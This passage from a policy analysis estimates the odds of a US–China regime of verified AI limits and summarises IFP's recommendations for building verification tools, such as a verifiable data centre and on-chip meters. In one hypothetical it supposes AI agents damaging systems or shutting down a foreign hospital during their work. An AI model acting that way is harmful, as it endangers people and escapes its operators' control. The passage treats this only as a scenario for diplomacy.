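The first figure could be too low, since the channel needs only a little follow-through, but the two countries often let such channels lapse. The last three could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The events of 2026 are so unusual that past diplomacy is a weaker guide than usual.

The 3% can be broken into parts. Suppose there is a 15% chance that both governments come to want verified limits by then, a 40% chance that they agree on terms if they do, and a 50% chance that good enough verification is ready if they agree. The result is

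0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

If AI labour made verification certain to be ready, the chance of a regime would double to 6%. Doubling the chance that both governments want limits would have the same effect. On these assumptions, better verification cannot raise the chance above 6%, because it does not help when the governments do not want a deal or cannot agree on one. These factors are not fully independent, though, since a government might become more interested in limits after seeing equipment that could enforce them without exposing its secrets.

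An agreement is more likely over a longer period. A 3% chance over about two years is roughly 1.5% a year, which would add up to about 14% over ten years if it stayed constant. But an agreement in 2036 could be too late to matter. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and that a simple METR forecast projects AI systems will do over 99% of AI research by 2032.

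### Preparing before there is an agreement

Because political interest could appear suddenly, IFP recommends building verification tools now. Its report contains 23 recommendations, six of them about verification:

- CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to develop and deploy verification technology.
- The consortium would set up test hardware that government, companies and charities could all use.
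- It would run prize competitions with money from philanthropists.
- It would coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify.
- Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start programmes on verification.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help.

The verifiable data centre may be the most valuable of these, since many of the methods in published designs have never been used together. Engineers could measure how much the equipment slows normal use, and hired attackers could try to cheat it. A failed test would show negotiators that they should not rely on the equipment, though a successful one would not prove that it could resist a state.

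Starting early matters because verification equipment takes time to develop. Suppose a serious accident made both governments willing to accept limits, and their interest lasted 18 months. If verification needed three years of preparation, a programme begun after the accident would finish too late, but one begun two years before it would be ready with six months to spare. The schedule is already tight for the slowest technology, meters inside chips. If work on them began at the start of 2027 and took the 5.5 to eight years cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, after the date in METR's forecast.

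IFP also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It separately recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to build their technical capacity for verification. Neither step commits a government to slow down, so both could happen under the present administration. IFP chose its proposals partly because they would cost little, or help with other problems, if automated research proved less dangerous than the letter's signatories fear.

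Seven other recommendations would instead extend the American lead, for example by tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage. More time could help if Washington used it to prepare an agreement. But the same controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain and to suspect that verification is another way of holding it back. IFP's package therefore suits a government that wants to keep its options open better than one that has decided to seek a treaty.

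### What would change the odds

A serious accident could change the chances of an international regime more than any technical advance, but its effect would depend on who suffered and whom they blamed. If a company's agents damaged systems in the company's home country, that government might become more willing to accept limits. If American agents shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might see it as an attack, and the two countries could move further from an agreement. A working incident channel would make governments more likely to treat such an event as an accident, so even this modest step affects the chances of broader agreements.

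Laws would be stronger evidence than speeches that governments are moving toward an international regime. If the United States and China each required developers to report large training runs and serious incidents to their own government, the two governments would have reports to compare and officials with the authority to compare them. The odds of a regime would also rise if the two governments published a definition of an incident, or if each let the other's engineers examine verification equipment before any treaty existed.

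American domestic politics could make an international regime more or less likely. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and WGCU reports that voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. But much of that opposition is about noise and pollution, and doesn't directly imply support for inspections. IFP worries that a political backlash could instead produce hurried measures such as a broad ban on data centres. A ban in one country would slow that country's developers but give it no information about its rival.

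The odds would fall if a crisis over Taiwan again closed the channels between the two governments, if either country came to believe it was about to win the AI race, or if secrets leaked through an early inspection scheme. A leak would give officials who had opposed the scheme a strong argument against any other. A trade dispute could also lower the odds, since the same officials handle AI and tariffs, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even a short written text on the "joint guardrails" at that meeting would be the first sign that the two governments are moving from warning each other about AI to accepting rules for it.
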